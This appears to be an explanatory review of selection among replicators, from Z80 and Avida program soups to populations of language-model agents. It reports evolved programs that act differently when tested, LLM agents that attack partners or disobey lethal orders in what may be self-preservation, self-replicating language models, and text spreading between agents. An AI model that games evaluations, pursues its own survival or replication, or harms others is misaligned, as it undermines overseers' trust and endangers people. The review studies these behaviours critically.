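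The tasks seem to matter more when compact copying is harder. In another experiment, Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two related instructions but left LDD, which copies a single byte. A replicator based on LDD has to build its own loop, and the version used for the robustness test needs 11 bytes. With tasks, such replicators consistently replaced the chains, though much more slowly than LDIR replicators had. Without tasks, they still had not fully replaced the chains after ten million epochs. The same reservation about the control applies, but the difference is larger here and suggests that rewarding useful work can change which copying method wins as well as which calculations survive.

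#### What a charge for running time changed

Cicala and colleagues also charged successful programs for the time they spent on the test. If a program takes k steps on average, the chance that its interaction goes ahead is

1 − C × k/512

where C is the strength of the penalty. At the usual setting of 0.3, a program that uses all 512 steps has a 70% chance. At the highest setting, 0.7, it has only a 30% chance, the same as if it had given a wrong answer.

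In 100 simulations at each of eight settings, stronger penalties led to shorter running times, mostly because programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. Solutions emerged at the same rate regardless of the penalty. The penalty therefore reduced the computation programs used without making them less useful, which makes sense because a correct answer never lowered a program's chances.

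A minority of programs behaved differently during the test than in real interactions. The register that carries the test number always holds zero in a real interaction, but a nonzero value in 15 of 16 tests. Some programs used this difference to halt only during the test, and others used it to skip their copying code during the test. In one program that calculates n², the two bytes of the block-copy instruction serve as part of an address during the test. In an interaction, the program jumps to a slightly different starting point, so the same two bytes run as an instruction that copies the program into its partner.

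Skipping the copy saves 32 to 46 steps, which at the usual penalty raises the chance of interacting by at most 2.7 percentage points. Over many generations, even an advantage this small can be enough for a trait to spread. Programs that halted only during the test became more common as the penalty increased, but the correlation was weak (0.21), and they remained uncommon. The penalty applied only to the test, so saving steps elsewhere would not have reduced it.

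#### Rewards were not enough for the harder tasks

A reward can preserve a solution only after some program has found it. When grids did not exchange programs, the programs solved nothing beyond linear tasks. Results were best when 5% of pairings could involve a program from another grid, and a rate of 50% made programs less likely to solve the harder tasks.

Using more programs didn't make up for this. Cicala and colleagues gave a single task to all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in one grid, and repeated this for each task. The programs solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks this way. Partial rewards for nearly right answers made no significant difference. Solutions to hard tasks usually descended from programs in grids with easier tasks, so the range of tasks seems to have mattered more than the size of the reward.

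They also replaced self-copying with copying by the simulator. In this version, whenever an interaction goes ahead, the simulator overwrites the second program with an exact copy of the first. Programs need no code for copying, so all 32 bytes are available for calculations. The table compares the share of runs that solved each kind of task, out of 2,000 runs of each version.

| Tasks | Programs copy themselves | Simulator copies programs |
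| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | large majority | large majority |
| Quadratic | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

A task counts as solved if at least 10% of the programs in its grid give the right answer for all 16 numbers, so most programs may fail it even in a successful run. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of extra space from that of exact copying. Programs that copied themselves reached their solutions by more varied routes, but this didn't help them solve more tasks. In this experiment, having to copy themselves made the programs less useful, and the simulator could spread good solutions without self-copying.

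## What changes when resources run out, cost something or are protected

If replicators take over because nothing constrains them, adding constraints should prevent or weaken the takeover. Researchers have tested this by letting resources run out, making every instruction consume a resource, and protecting against overwriting. Nearly all of their simulated worlds also cap the population, so the results concern open access and non-depleting resources rather than unlimited growth.

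### One scarce resource, one winner

Suppose that all programs live on a single resource that flows into their world at a constant rate, and let R be the amount available at a given moment. Each program of a certain type makes copies at the rate b × R and dies at the rate d. The number of such programs, n, then changes as follows:

dn/dt = n (b × R − d)

The type grows while the resource level R is above d/b and shrinks while R is below it. Ecologists call this break-even level R*. When a type lives alone, it multiplies and draws the resource down until R reaches its R*. At that level, any type with a higher R* shrinks, while a type with a lower R* still grows and draws the resource down further. The type that can survive on the least resource therefore excludes the others.

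This isn't always the type that grows fastest when the resource is plentiful. In the table, the fast type has b = 0.5 and d = 2, and the slow type has b = 0.2 and d = 0.4.

| Resource level R | Growth rate of the fast type | Growth rate of the slow type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0 |

If the resource does not deplete, R stays at 10 and the fast type takes over. If it depletes, the slow type draws R down to 2 and the fast type dies out. Depletion changes which type takes over, but only one does in either case.

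The argument assumes that R settles at a constant level. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* mentions an exception from theoretical ecology, in which three or more species displace each other in endless cycles and can coexist on fewer resources than there are species.

### Why several resources can support several types

Now suppose there are two resources, and type A can use only one and type B only the other. The world has room for 3,000 programs. The users of each resource share its inflow equally, but no program can use more than one unit per step. If r is the amount a program receives, A copies itself at the rate 1.1 × (1 + r) and B at 1 + r, so A copies itself 10% faster than B when both receive the same amount.

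With an inflow of 10,000 units of each resource per step, every program gets its full unit. A always copies at 2.2 and B at 2.0, so A takes over. With an inflow of 600 units, the rates depend on the mix:

- With 2,700 As and 300 Bs, each A gets 0.22 units and copies at 1.34, while each B gets a full unit and copies at 2.0. B gains.
- With 300 As and 2,700 Bs, A copies at 2.2 and B at 1.22. A gains.

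The population settles at about 1,745 As and 1,255 Bs. Each type does better when it is rare, which biologists call negative frequency dependence. This protects B only while resources are scarce. Above an inflow of about 2,450 units, As copy faster than 2.0 even when they make up almost the whole population, so a rare B can't come back.

### The Avida experiments

Avida is the main system in which researchers have tested this with self-copying programs. Each program has its own memory and virtual processor, and the simulator speeds up the processors of programs that perform certain logical calculations. *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow, 2005) distinguishes three kinds of resource in Avida: a baseline supply of processor time, which every program always receives; the rewards for calculations; and space, which is always limited.

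In most early work on Avida, rewards did not run out, so a calculation earned the same bonus however many programs performed it. Mirmomeni and colleagues note that such a world has no negative frequency dependence. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues studied rewards that do run out. They used a configuration, which they credit to T. F. Cooper and Charles Ofria, in which each use of a reward leaves less of it for other programs.

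Chow and colleagues set up populations of 3,000 programs in which nine calculations each drew on a separate resource. They seeded each population with a simple replicator that could perform none of these calculations, and offspring replaced randomly chosen programs. Each resource flowed in at a constant rate and drained away at 1% per update, the time in which an average program executes 30 instructions. They tested inflow rates from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update, with 25 runs at each rate, and then counted species, meaning clusters of programs with close common ancestry.

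| Inflow of each resource | Typical result |
| --- | --- |
| Very low | programs live on the basal supply and ignore the rewards |
| Intermediate | several species coexist, at most six |
| Very high | one fast-copying species performs only the simplest calculations |

At the lowest inflow, even an unused resource never exceeds 10 units (0.1 divided by 1%), which is too little to make up for the instructions a calculation takes. At the highest inflow, the resources hardly deplete, and the fastest copier wins, as in the example with 10,000 units.

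The coexistence at intermediate inflows was stable. In a run with six species, the team introduced each species in small numbers into a population of the other five, and each one recovered. With mutation off, their numbers soon settled. One species used five of the resources and another used only one, but each took a larger share of at least one resource than any other species did.

The species counts depend on a threshold for how different two clusters must be to count as separate species. Chow calibrated this threshold on 50 populations with non-depleting rewards, assuming that each should contain one species, and chose a value that gave this answer in 75% of them. This calibration partly builds in the result that non-depleting rewards leave one species.

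The family trees are better evidence. In a typical run without a lasting split, all the survivors shared an ancestor that lived about 50,000 updates before the end. In a run with four species, the branches separated around update 100,000 and all four lasted for the remaining 300,000 updates. But at every inflow rate, at least one run in 50 produced no lasting split, so resources that can run out allow coexistence but don't guarantee it.

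A program that can use every resource doesn't necessarily win either. Chow seeded some runs with a generalist that performed all nine calculations. In one run, its descendants lost most of their abilities and divided into four species, one using four resources and the other three using one each.

The number of species seems to depend more on the supply of resources than on a population's history. Olson (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, cut Avida populations to as few as one program, and in the long run the average number of species was the same as without the cut. The populations also evolved to use the same resources, although the species kept changing.

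The number of separate resources matters as well as the total supply. Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024) vary the number of resources in their Avida experiments, described in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*. In their baseline world, four tasks draw on one resource with an inflow of 400 units. To let specialists coexist, they give each task its own resource with an inflow of 100 units, which keeps the total the same.

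Species can also supply each other with resources. In *Evolution of Resource Competition between Mutually Dependent Digital Organisms*, using either of two depletable resources produces the other as waste. Two types of program evolved, each using the other's waste. With mutation turned off, their numbers rose and fell, sometimes regularly and sometimes irregularly.

### The same transition in simulated cells

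Coexistence under scarcity also occurs outside Avida. *Transition to diversification by competition for resources in catalytic reaction networks* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2014) simulated 100 primitive cells containing molecules that help each other replicate. Each of the 200 kinds of molecule needed its own resource, which diffused in from outside at a speed D. A cell divided once it contained 1,000 molecules, and the simulator then removed a random cell.

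With D = 1, all cells ended up with the same combination of three main molecules. With D = 0.1, two types of cell coexisted for over 100 generations, and with D = 0.01 there were six. Kamimura and Kaneko calculated that the cells' maximum consumption should match the maximum inflow when D is about 0.11 to 0.13. Diversity in the simulations began to increase when D fell to about 0.1, close to this estimate.

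They explain the transition by a change in the growth law. While resources are plentiful, a type grows in proportion to its number, dn/dt = k × n. When a type runs short of a resource that only it uses, twice as many cells get half as much each, so the whole type grows at a constant rate, dn/dt = k. This is the growth law k × n^q with q = 0, which is further from exponential growth than the parabolic case. In a population of fixed size, the shares then settle in proportion to k. A type with twice the rate constant of its competitor ends up with two thirds of the population instead of all of it.

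This explanation holds only if each type has its own limiting resource. Kamimura and Kaneko agree that when all cells compete for a single limited resource, only the fittest type survives.

### When every instruction costs energy

In the Avida experiments, programs always had some processor time without having to earn it. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) limited processor time by making programs use energy to run. Their soup contains 16,384 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. Every program receives 24 units of energy per epoch, uses one unit for each instruction, and keeps what is left, up to 255 units.

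The two programs in a pair run at the same time on separate processors. At each step, a program's chance of executing the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with more energy runs faster. Memory is unprotected, as in BFF, so either program may overwrite the other.

#### The STEAL instruction

Jha and colleagues also added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner. The program that executes it usually receives only 80% of what the partner loses, and the rest disappears. The table shows how a program's energy changes in one encounter if copying uses 11 units, as they assume, and STEAL takes 16.

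| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains 12.8 more units by stealing, whatever its partner does. But if both steal, each gains 9.8 units instead of the 13 it would gain if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard models, the equivalent of stealing takes over when individuals meet at random and don't remember earlier encounters.

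In the Z80 soup, stealing instead fell to a low level at every fixed amount the team tried, and also when programs could set the amount themselves. Non-stealing programs saved energy from one epoch to the next and then ran faster than their partners. In one encounter the team traced, a non-stealing program overwrote a stealing program before the stealing program had finished.

#### Is starvation the reason?

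Jha and colleagues argue that stealing programs starve themselves. Suppose that a copy takes L instructions and that the program steals at each of them. The pair then runs out of energy before the copy is complete if

2ε < L × (1 + (1 − α) × δ)

where ε is the energy each program receives per epoch, δ is the amount that STEAL takes, and α is the fraction that reaches the program executing it. With ε = 24, L = 11 and α = 0.8, this happens when δ is above about 16.8, unless the programs have savings.

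To check that mutations weren't breaking the stealing programs, the team turned mutation off. They placed working replicators in 1% of a random soup and separately put the STEAL instruction into 1% of it. Stealing programs never reached 20% of the population. Stealing also fell sharply when δ rose from 16 to 32, as the formula predicts. But if the two placements were independent, only one or two of the 16,384 programs would have started with both a working copier and STEAL, so the test may have given stealing replicators little chance.

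A larger set of runs casts doubt on the starvation explanation. The team varied α from 0.25 to 0.95 and δ from 4 to 64, with ten runs for each combination. On average, 17% to 21% of programs stole, with no clear trend as α increased. At α = 0.95, by the formula, starvation should not occur until δ exceeds about 67, which is above every value tested, yet stealing was no more common there. Stealing also didn't become steadily rarer as δ increased: the average was 8% at δ = 24 but 30% at δ = 64. Starvation may stop some stealing programs, but it can't be the main limit on stealing in all of these runs.

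The order of events seems to matter more. In a simpler model, Jha and colleagues compared rules for which program gets to copy itself. Stealing took over when the rule used each program's energy after an encounter, even though mutual stealing drained energy. Non-stealing took over when the rule used energy before the encounter. When programs inherited the timing rule as well as the tendency to steal, non-stealing won unless mutual stealing increased the total energy, and even then non-stealing kept a substantial share.

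Stealing also became common in one version of the Z80 world, where the program with more energy always ran first and programs with more than 128 units received no free energy. Making instructions use energy therefore doesn't reliably suppress stealing.

#### Who pays, and for what

Some replicators used other programs' resources to copy themselves. In runs without STEAL, Jha and colleagues tried deducting resources from the program whose memory a processor was using, rather than from the program that the processor belonged to. Replicators then evolved that moved into their partner's code and used it to write copies back, so the resources were deducted from the partner. These replicators persisted almost only on a grid, where the same neighbors met repeatedly.

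Uneven energy also changed which replicators evolved. When the energy supply depended on a program's position, populations with random pairing remained simple replicators with little energy (the paper's term is "collapse", though they did not die out). When programs met only their four nearest neighbors, more complex replicators evolved in the energy-rich areas and later spread to the poorer ones.

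Scarcity can also favor programs that do useful work. In another experiment, programs received free energy only when their reserves were low, and could earn more by solving addition problems. They solved fewer problems when free energy was easier to get. Limiting energy encouraged this kind of work, but the programs still had to copy themselves to persist.

Jha and colleagues call the non-stealing programs cooperative, but acknowledge that these still reproduce by overwriting others. A non-replicator is erased whether or not the program that overwrites it also steals. The energy requirement changed whether replicators took each other's energy, but non-replicators remained as easy to overwrite as in BFF.

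### Protection against overwriting

Tierra and Avida both prevent programs from overwriting each other. Avida also keeps the programs' code separate, and the experiments by Chow and colleagues had no parasites like Tierra's. Replicators still displace other programs in both, because the simulator deletes programs to make room for newborns and only replicators produce them.

Write protection stops programs from overwriting each other's code, but non-replicators can still lose their places to newborns. For example, if newborns replace a random 1% of the population at each step, half of the non-replicators are gone after 69 steps and 99.9% after about 690.

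A world could protect non-replicators by allowing newborns only into empty places. The replicators would fill those places and then stop increasing in number. They might still become the majority, but without displacing any non-replicators. If programs also die for other reasons, such as errors or old age, replicators eventually fill the places they leave. A non-replicator has no offspring to replace it, so it needs protection from every cause of death, not just from its neighbors.

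Without write protection, replicators may destroy each other. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Coreworld's hand-written replicators soon died out because they overwrote their neighbors as they copied themselves. The copying noise described earlier may also have contributed.

Open access doesn't have to end this way. It doesn't in BFF and the Z80 worlds, because a replicator there can overwrite exactly one partner instead of damaging parts of several programs. Jha and colleagues note that many real systems restrict access to each other's internal state, and say they haven't tested the range between shared and private memory.

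### Can replicators exhaust what they live on?

Selection can also favor traits that destroy a population. In the tragedy of the commons, each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, but all of them lose when it runs out. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when natural selection drives a population extinct in this or a similar way.

The one-resource model shows how this could happen. Suppose the resource regrows instead of flowing in from outside, but only while R is above 1. A population with an R* of 2 keeps R at 2 and can live indefinitely. Then a mutant with an R* of 0.8 appears. It can grow at R = 2, so it spreads and draws the resource down. It stops growing only when R falls below 0.8, and by then the resource can no longer recover. R falls to zero and every program that depends on the resource dies, including the mutant. Like the slow type earlier, the mutant wins because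 it can survive on less.

With a constant inflow, the same mutant would just settle at a lower R. The experiments described here are therefore poor tests of evolutionary suicide. Avida's basal supply can't run out, and the Z80 programs in the standard setup receive their 24 units per epoch however much they waste. Jha and colleagues found that populations that copied more often ended up with less energy, but the supply never failed.

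The closest case in these simulations is the BFF run described earlier, in which replicators filled the soup with zeros and died out, and a different family of replicators later took over. So even after a complete collapse, non-replicators may be in the majority only temporarily.

Scarcity can make programs less active. Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) gave Avida populations a slowly diminishing resource and found that programs could evolve to sleep in response, even though sleeping meant missing opportunities. A program that sleeps at the right time may itself reproduce better, so this result isn't evidence that selection favors restraint for the sake of the population.

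### Why limits do not help programs that make no copies

The worlds in the table had different limits, but none of these limits gave non-replicators a lasting advantage.

| System | What was free | What was limited | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avida, non-depleting rewards | rewards for calculations | room | usually one dominant species |
| Avida, depletable rewards at intermediate inflow | basal processor time | room, nine separate rewards | several species, at most six |
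| Simulated cells, fast supply | resources, in effect | number of cells | one type of cell |
| Simulated cells, slow supply | nothing | number of cells, 200 resources | six types at D = 0.01 |
| Z80 soup, equal energy | overwriting the partner | room, energy | replicators that seldom steal |
| Z80 soup, uneven energy, random pairing | overwriting the partner | room, energy | simple replicators with little energy |
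| Tierra | reading and executing others' code | room, processor time, writing | changing communities of hosts and parasites |
| BFF | overwriting the partner | room, instructions per encounter | takeover by a family of replicators in many runs |
| Coreworld, hand-written replicators | writing to any address | room, execution | replicators died out |

A short calculation explains the pattern. Let replicators make copies at the rate b and die at the rate d₁, and let non-replicators die at the rate d₂. The ratio of replicators to non-replicators then grows at the rate

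b − d₁ + d₂

If a limit affects the survival of replicators and non-replicators equally, the death rates d₁ and d₂ cancel out, and the change in the ratio between the two groups depends only on the copying rate b. Scarcity can lower b, which slows the takeover, but it can't make b negative. At b = 0, copying stops and the ratio stays the same. Non-replicators increase relative to replicators only if the replicators' death rate exceeds theirs by more than b.

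Replicators can run that risk by accident. In Coreworld, their own copying, or the noise in it, destroyed them. But none of the limits on energy or rewards was designed to penalize copying itself. These limits changed which replicators won and how many types persisted.

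## Selection in populations of language-model agents

The replicators so far have been molecules or short pieces of code, but researchers have recently begun similar experiments with AI agents. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a language model that other software calls repeatedly and allows to act, for example by sending messages. Selection can act on agents under the same three conditions as on programs: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. The copying can be done by a rule that the researchers wrote, by a simulator that creates offspring when an agent requests them, or by the model itself.

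### A market that selects among prompts

The clearest experiment so far, reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), simulates a market of 20 agents that answer arithmetic questions. The simulation copies agents according to a rule the researchers set. All the agents run on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of a run's 25 rounds, every agent gets the same question, which involves two multiplications of five-digit numbers and a subtraction.

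Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fines agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charges them one unit for every token they write (a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). When an agent's balance falls below zero, the simulator removes it and picks one of the five most profitable agents at random as the parent of a new agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrites the parent's prompt "with variation" for the new agent to use.

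The agents don't know how the market pays or that they can go bankrupt. They also get no feedback and have no memory of earlier rounds, so they can't plan to survive. Any change in the population comes from which prompts the simulator copies and how the rewriting alters them.

The two markets are about equally harsh at first. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units per round on average if errors are fined. An agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units if tokens are charged, and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, an agent must be right 80% of the time in the market that fines errors, or answer in at most 100 tokens in the market that charges for them.

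Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments, in which the simulator removed two random agents per round and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
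| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the leading lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The neutral condition is useful because a trait can change without selection. Random removal makes the covariance term of the Price equation zero on average, so a steady trend in this condition must come from rewriting. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but ten runs are too few to rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more careful.

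Rewriting might therefore explain some of the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors, though probably less than half, because the simulator replaced agents there only about a third as often. Final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but final token use was not, so we can't attribute the rise in token use to selection. The evidence for selection is stronger in the market that charged for tokens, because accuracy and token use both ended far below the neutral condition there, while rewriting seems to raise them.

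The token charge also led to a takeover in eight of the ten runs, with all the final agents descending from a single founder. Faster turnover can't explain this, because the simulator replaced about two agents per round in the neutral condition as well.

The result comes from a world with only 20 places, where one lineage could grow only by displacing others. The payments never ran out, however many agents earned them, and agents couldn't overwrite each other.

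### Why accuracy fell when only tokens had a price

Accuracy fell by almost three quarters in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute this to correlated traits, which change together under selection because they depend on the same mechanism. Agents that wrote more tokens were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in all three conditions. Token use therefore statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

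The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode, so it could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps in its answer. A prompt that discouraged writing therefore saved tokens but also prevented the calculation. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word", whereas the market that fined errors produced instructions such as "Double-check your calculations".

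In terms of the Price equation, fitness covaried negatively with accuracy, because fitness depended only on token use and accurate agents used more tokens. Selection therefore acted against accuracy. This differs slightly from the loss of unneeded code in program soups, where a function can disappear just because nothing preserves it.

The correlation between answer length and accuracy depends on the setup. With a calculator, the agents could have given short, accurate answers, and the same penalty on length might not have reduced accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that writing out the steps improves accuracy. They point out that anticipating unknown correlations is harder.

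Several other choices limit what the experiment can tell us about real markets:

- The team tested one model on one kind of task, after a pilot in which they adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts.
- They imposed the copying rule. In a real market, people would have to notice which agents are profitable and copy their prompts.
- The agents didn't trade or communicate with each other.
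- No market priced both accuracy and tokens. A customer who checks the answers would soon stop paying for an accuracy of 10%, so the collapse is most relevant to work that nobody verifies.

Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their design is close to an evolutionary algorithm. Their work shows that these conditions are sufficient for selection to change agents' behavior, but it does not show that the conditions are common.

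### Agents that can choose to reproduce

In other simulations, agents decide when to reproduce, and the simulator then creates the offspring. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The language-model agents use one or two units of energy each step, gain 50 from a food source, and die when they have none left. Reproduction takes 150 units. The agents receive these rules but no instruction to survive or reproduce.

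When food was plentiful and agents couldn't attack or share, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths. This is the closest any of these agent studies comes to unlimited growth. Running so many agents was expensive, so the team used only one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

Masumori and Ikegami describe the reproduction as spontaneous and suggest an intrinsic drive. But the prompt required agents to choose one of six actions at every step, including reproduction. An agent that chose at random would also reproduce once it had enough energy and picked that action. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk but report no similar baseline for reproduction.

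In another test, pairs of agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked its partner in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Adding one sentence that called the situation a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%.

All the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and condition. If so, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from five in six trials to one in six, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The headline figure of over 80% comes from a few trials of one model. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier.

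In a third test, agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison. Three models that always obeyed when the path was safe obeyed in only a third of the trials with poison, while three others obeyed in all of them. Refusing may indicate self-preservation, but an agent might also reason that it can't collect the treasure if it dies on the way.

#### Pressure from the cost of food

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food agents needed. The title refers to a psychological law that performance peaks under moderate stress. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could gather food, trade, attack and move around a grid. Eight food sources each regrew three units per turn, so in the long run the grid could feed 12 agents if each needed two units per turn, but only three if each needed seven.

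| Food cost per turn | Trades | Turns in the run | Trades per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure. Agents did trade most at a cost of five, but that result comes from a single run. The last column also suggests that agents traded less at a cost of seven mainly because they died sooner. In earlier, less controlled runs at even higher costs, agents did little besides moving and died within 5 to 12 turns.

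In another run, two agents could reproduce if one proposed and the other accepted. The agents tried to reproduce 17 times, produced three offspring and never attacked each other. In a run with the same food cost but no reproduction, there were 76 attacks. Pasichnyk infers that competition for mates eliminates aggression, but this inference is weak because the run with reproduction was also shorter, used a smaller grid and allowed agents to send messages.

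#### Inherited moral types

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated hunter-gatherers as agents with one of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their family, reciprocal agents about those who return the favor, and universal agents about everyone. All four types have instructions to maximize survival and reproduction. Offspring inherit their parent's type unchanged, so selection can act on the types, but no new ones can arise.

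Each run started with two agents of each type. After 80 steps, universal agents were still present in 12 of 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed each other, because they regarded other selfish agents as the most dangerous competitors.

Selection among agents thus doesn't always favor selfish behavior. But the rules handicapped selfish agents. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent, and Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as giving their offspring no care. Chance also played a large part, because each type had only two founders.

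### Selection or patterns learned in training?

Language-model agents can behave as if they had evolved even when no selection has occurred in the simulation. A language model has learned from human writing about hunger, fighting and families, and it may reproduce the behavior this writing describes as soon as a prompt presents a similar situation. Attributing a behavior to selection requires evidence of inherited differences and of a change over generations larger than copying alone would produce.

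In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with limited lifespans spend energy to reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits. In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), six agents operated on the real internet for about twelve weeks, each with a budget for its own running costs. An agent was supposed to "die" when its budget ran out, but the researchers report no reproduction.

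| Study | What creates new agents | What they inherit | Can selection change behavior? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | the researchers' rule | a reworded prompt | yes, as the neutral condition confirms |
| Zhou and colleagues | the simulator, at an agent's request | moral type | yes, among four fixed types |
| *TerraLingua* | the simulator, at an agent's request | altered personality traits | yes, in principle |
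| Pasichnyk | the simulator, when a pair agrees | a mix of physical and social attributes | hardly, with three births |
| Masumori and Ikegami | the simulator, at an agent's request | no described differences | no |
| Masumori and colleagues | nothing | nothing | no |

Selection inside the simulation doesn't seem to explain the attacks in the Sugarscape-style study. The attack rates given above come from trials with two agents and no earlier generations. GPT-4o and one Gemini model also attacked in a longer simulation with reproduction, but the study describes no inherited differences for selection to act on. Different models behaved differently under identical rules, and adding a single sentence changed what some of them did. These results suggest that the behavior comes from the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

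Masumori and Ikegami credit the first stage of training, in which models learn from human text. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The differences between models could also come from later stages, in which companies train models to follow instructions and behave well.

The six OpenLife agents also changed without selection. Their software originally included instructions not to pursue self-preservation or replication and to stay silent when idle. After Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life, self-initiated activity rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous development from the effect of the new description. No agent earned enough to keep running, and the team eventually gave each one $15 a day.

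Training resembles selection in that it keeps the changes to a model that improve its score. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares training a model to an individual organism's development. On this view, selection acts between whole models and their lineages, as people copy, modify, keep or abandon them. This distinction seems right, because training adjusts one model rather than changing the shares of different types in a population. A survival-related habit can therefore be present in every agent from the start, and selection may later make it more or less common.

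### When the model does the copying

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied language models that copy themselves by producing text that trains their offspring. The copying errors are the mutations. The evolving models had about 27,000 parameters each, whereas even small practical models have hundreds of millions. The experiments ran in a closed environment without network access.

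In a population of 100 models, each with a fixed computing budget, the share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. Almost all lineages died out in that time, and in three early generations only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. Two mutations account for the improvement, and both spread to all the surviving models.

The result depended on counting only offspring that could reproduce. In another run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant that had almost stopped training its offspring then took 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

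Content that did not affect reproduction slowly decayed. In one lineage, 26 of 100 such facts contained errors after 300 steps. When Hintze instead let models copy their internal numbers directly, with deliberate mutations, 12 populations evolved to switch mutation off, so they still replicated but could no longer adapt.

Copying of this kind doesn't yet work well for larger models. When Hintze trained a copy of a small but practical model on its parent's output, the copy learned to reproduce the inherited text almost perfectly but kept only about a third of the parent's advantage over chance on standard tests. Hintze considers replicating a large model this way technically and economically infeasible for now.

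### Text that spreads between agents

Text can also replicate without producing a new model or agent. This happens when an agent reads a text and acts on it in a way that makes other agents read the same content. The agents are hosts, and the text is a parasite in the sense used earlier, because it relies on their processing to spread. The hosts don't need to want to reproduce.

The reproduction number, R, works for texts as it does for programs. Suppose 20 agents read each copy of a text, and each has a 3% chance of passing on one working copy. R is then 0.6, and the text dies out after an average of 2.5 copies, including the original. At 10%, R is 2 and the text can spread. Its spread depends on who can write to the messages, files and memories that agents read. Room is also limited, because an agent can take in only so much text at a time.

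Pilgrim and colleagues say their market could be seen as an experiment on memes (units of culture that people copy from each other) in system prompts. The prompts also show that a text can have heredity without exact copying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworded every prompt it passed on, yet the instruction to stay silent persisted and spread. But the researchers' rule selected and copied these prompts, so the agents that read them didn't spread them.

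Text passed between agents more directly in a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which Pilgrim and colleagues describe. In each generation of a donation game, the more successful half of the agents survived and gave advice to newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those running on GPT-4o. Without a neutral condition, the experiment can't show how much of these changes came from selection rather than from the way each model rewrites advice.

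*TerraLingua* comes closest to showing text with its own line of descent. Its agents leave written notes that can outlast them, and other agents read, revise and build on these notes. In one run, proposals to cooperate developed into an energy-sharing protocol and then a master plan. The researchers drew a family tree of such notes showing how many later notes descend from each, a measure similar to R. However, another language model inferred these links from the records, and a note that builds on an earlier one isn't necessarily a copy of it.

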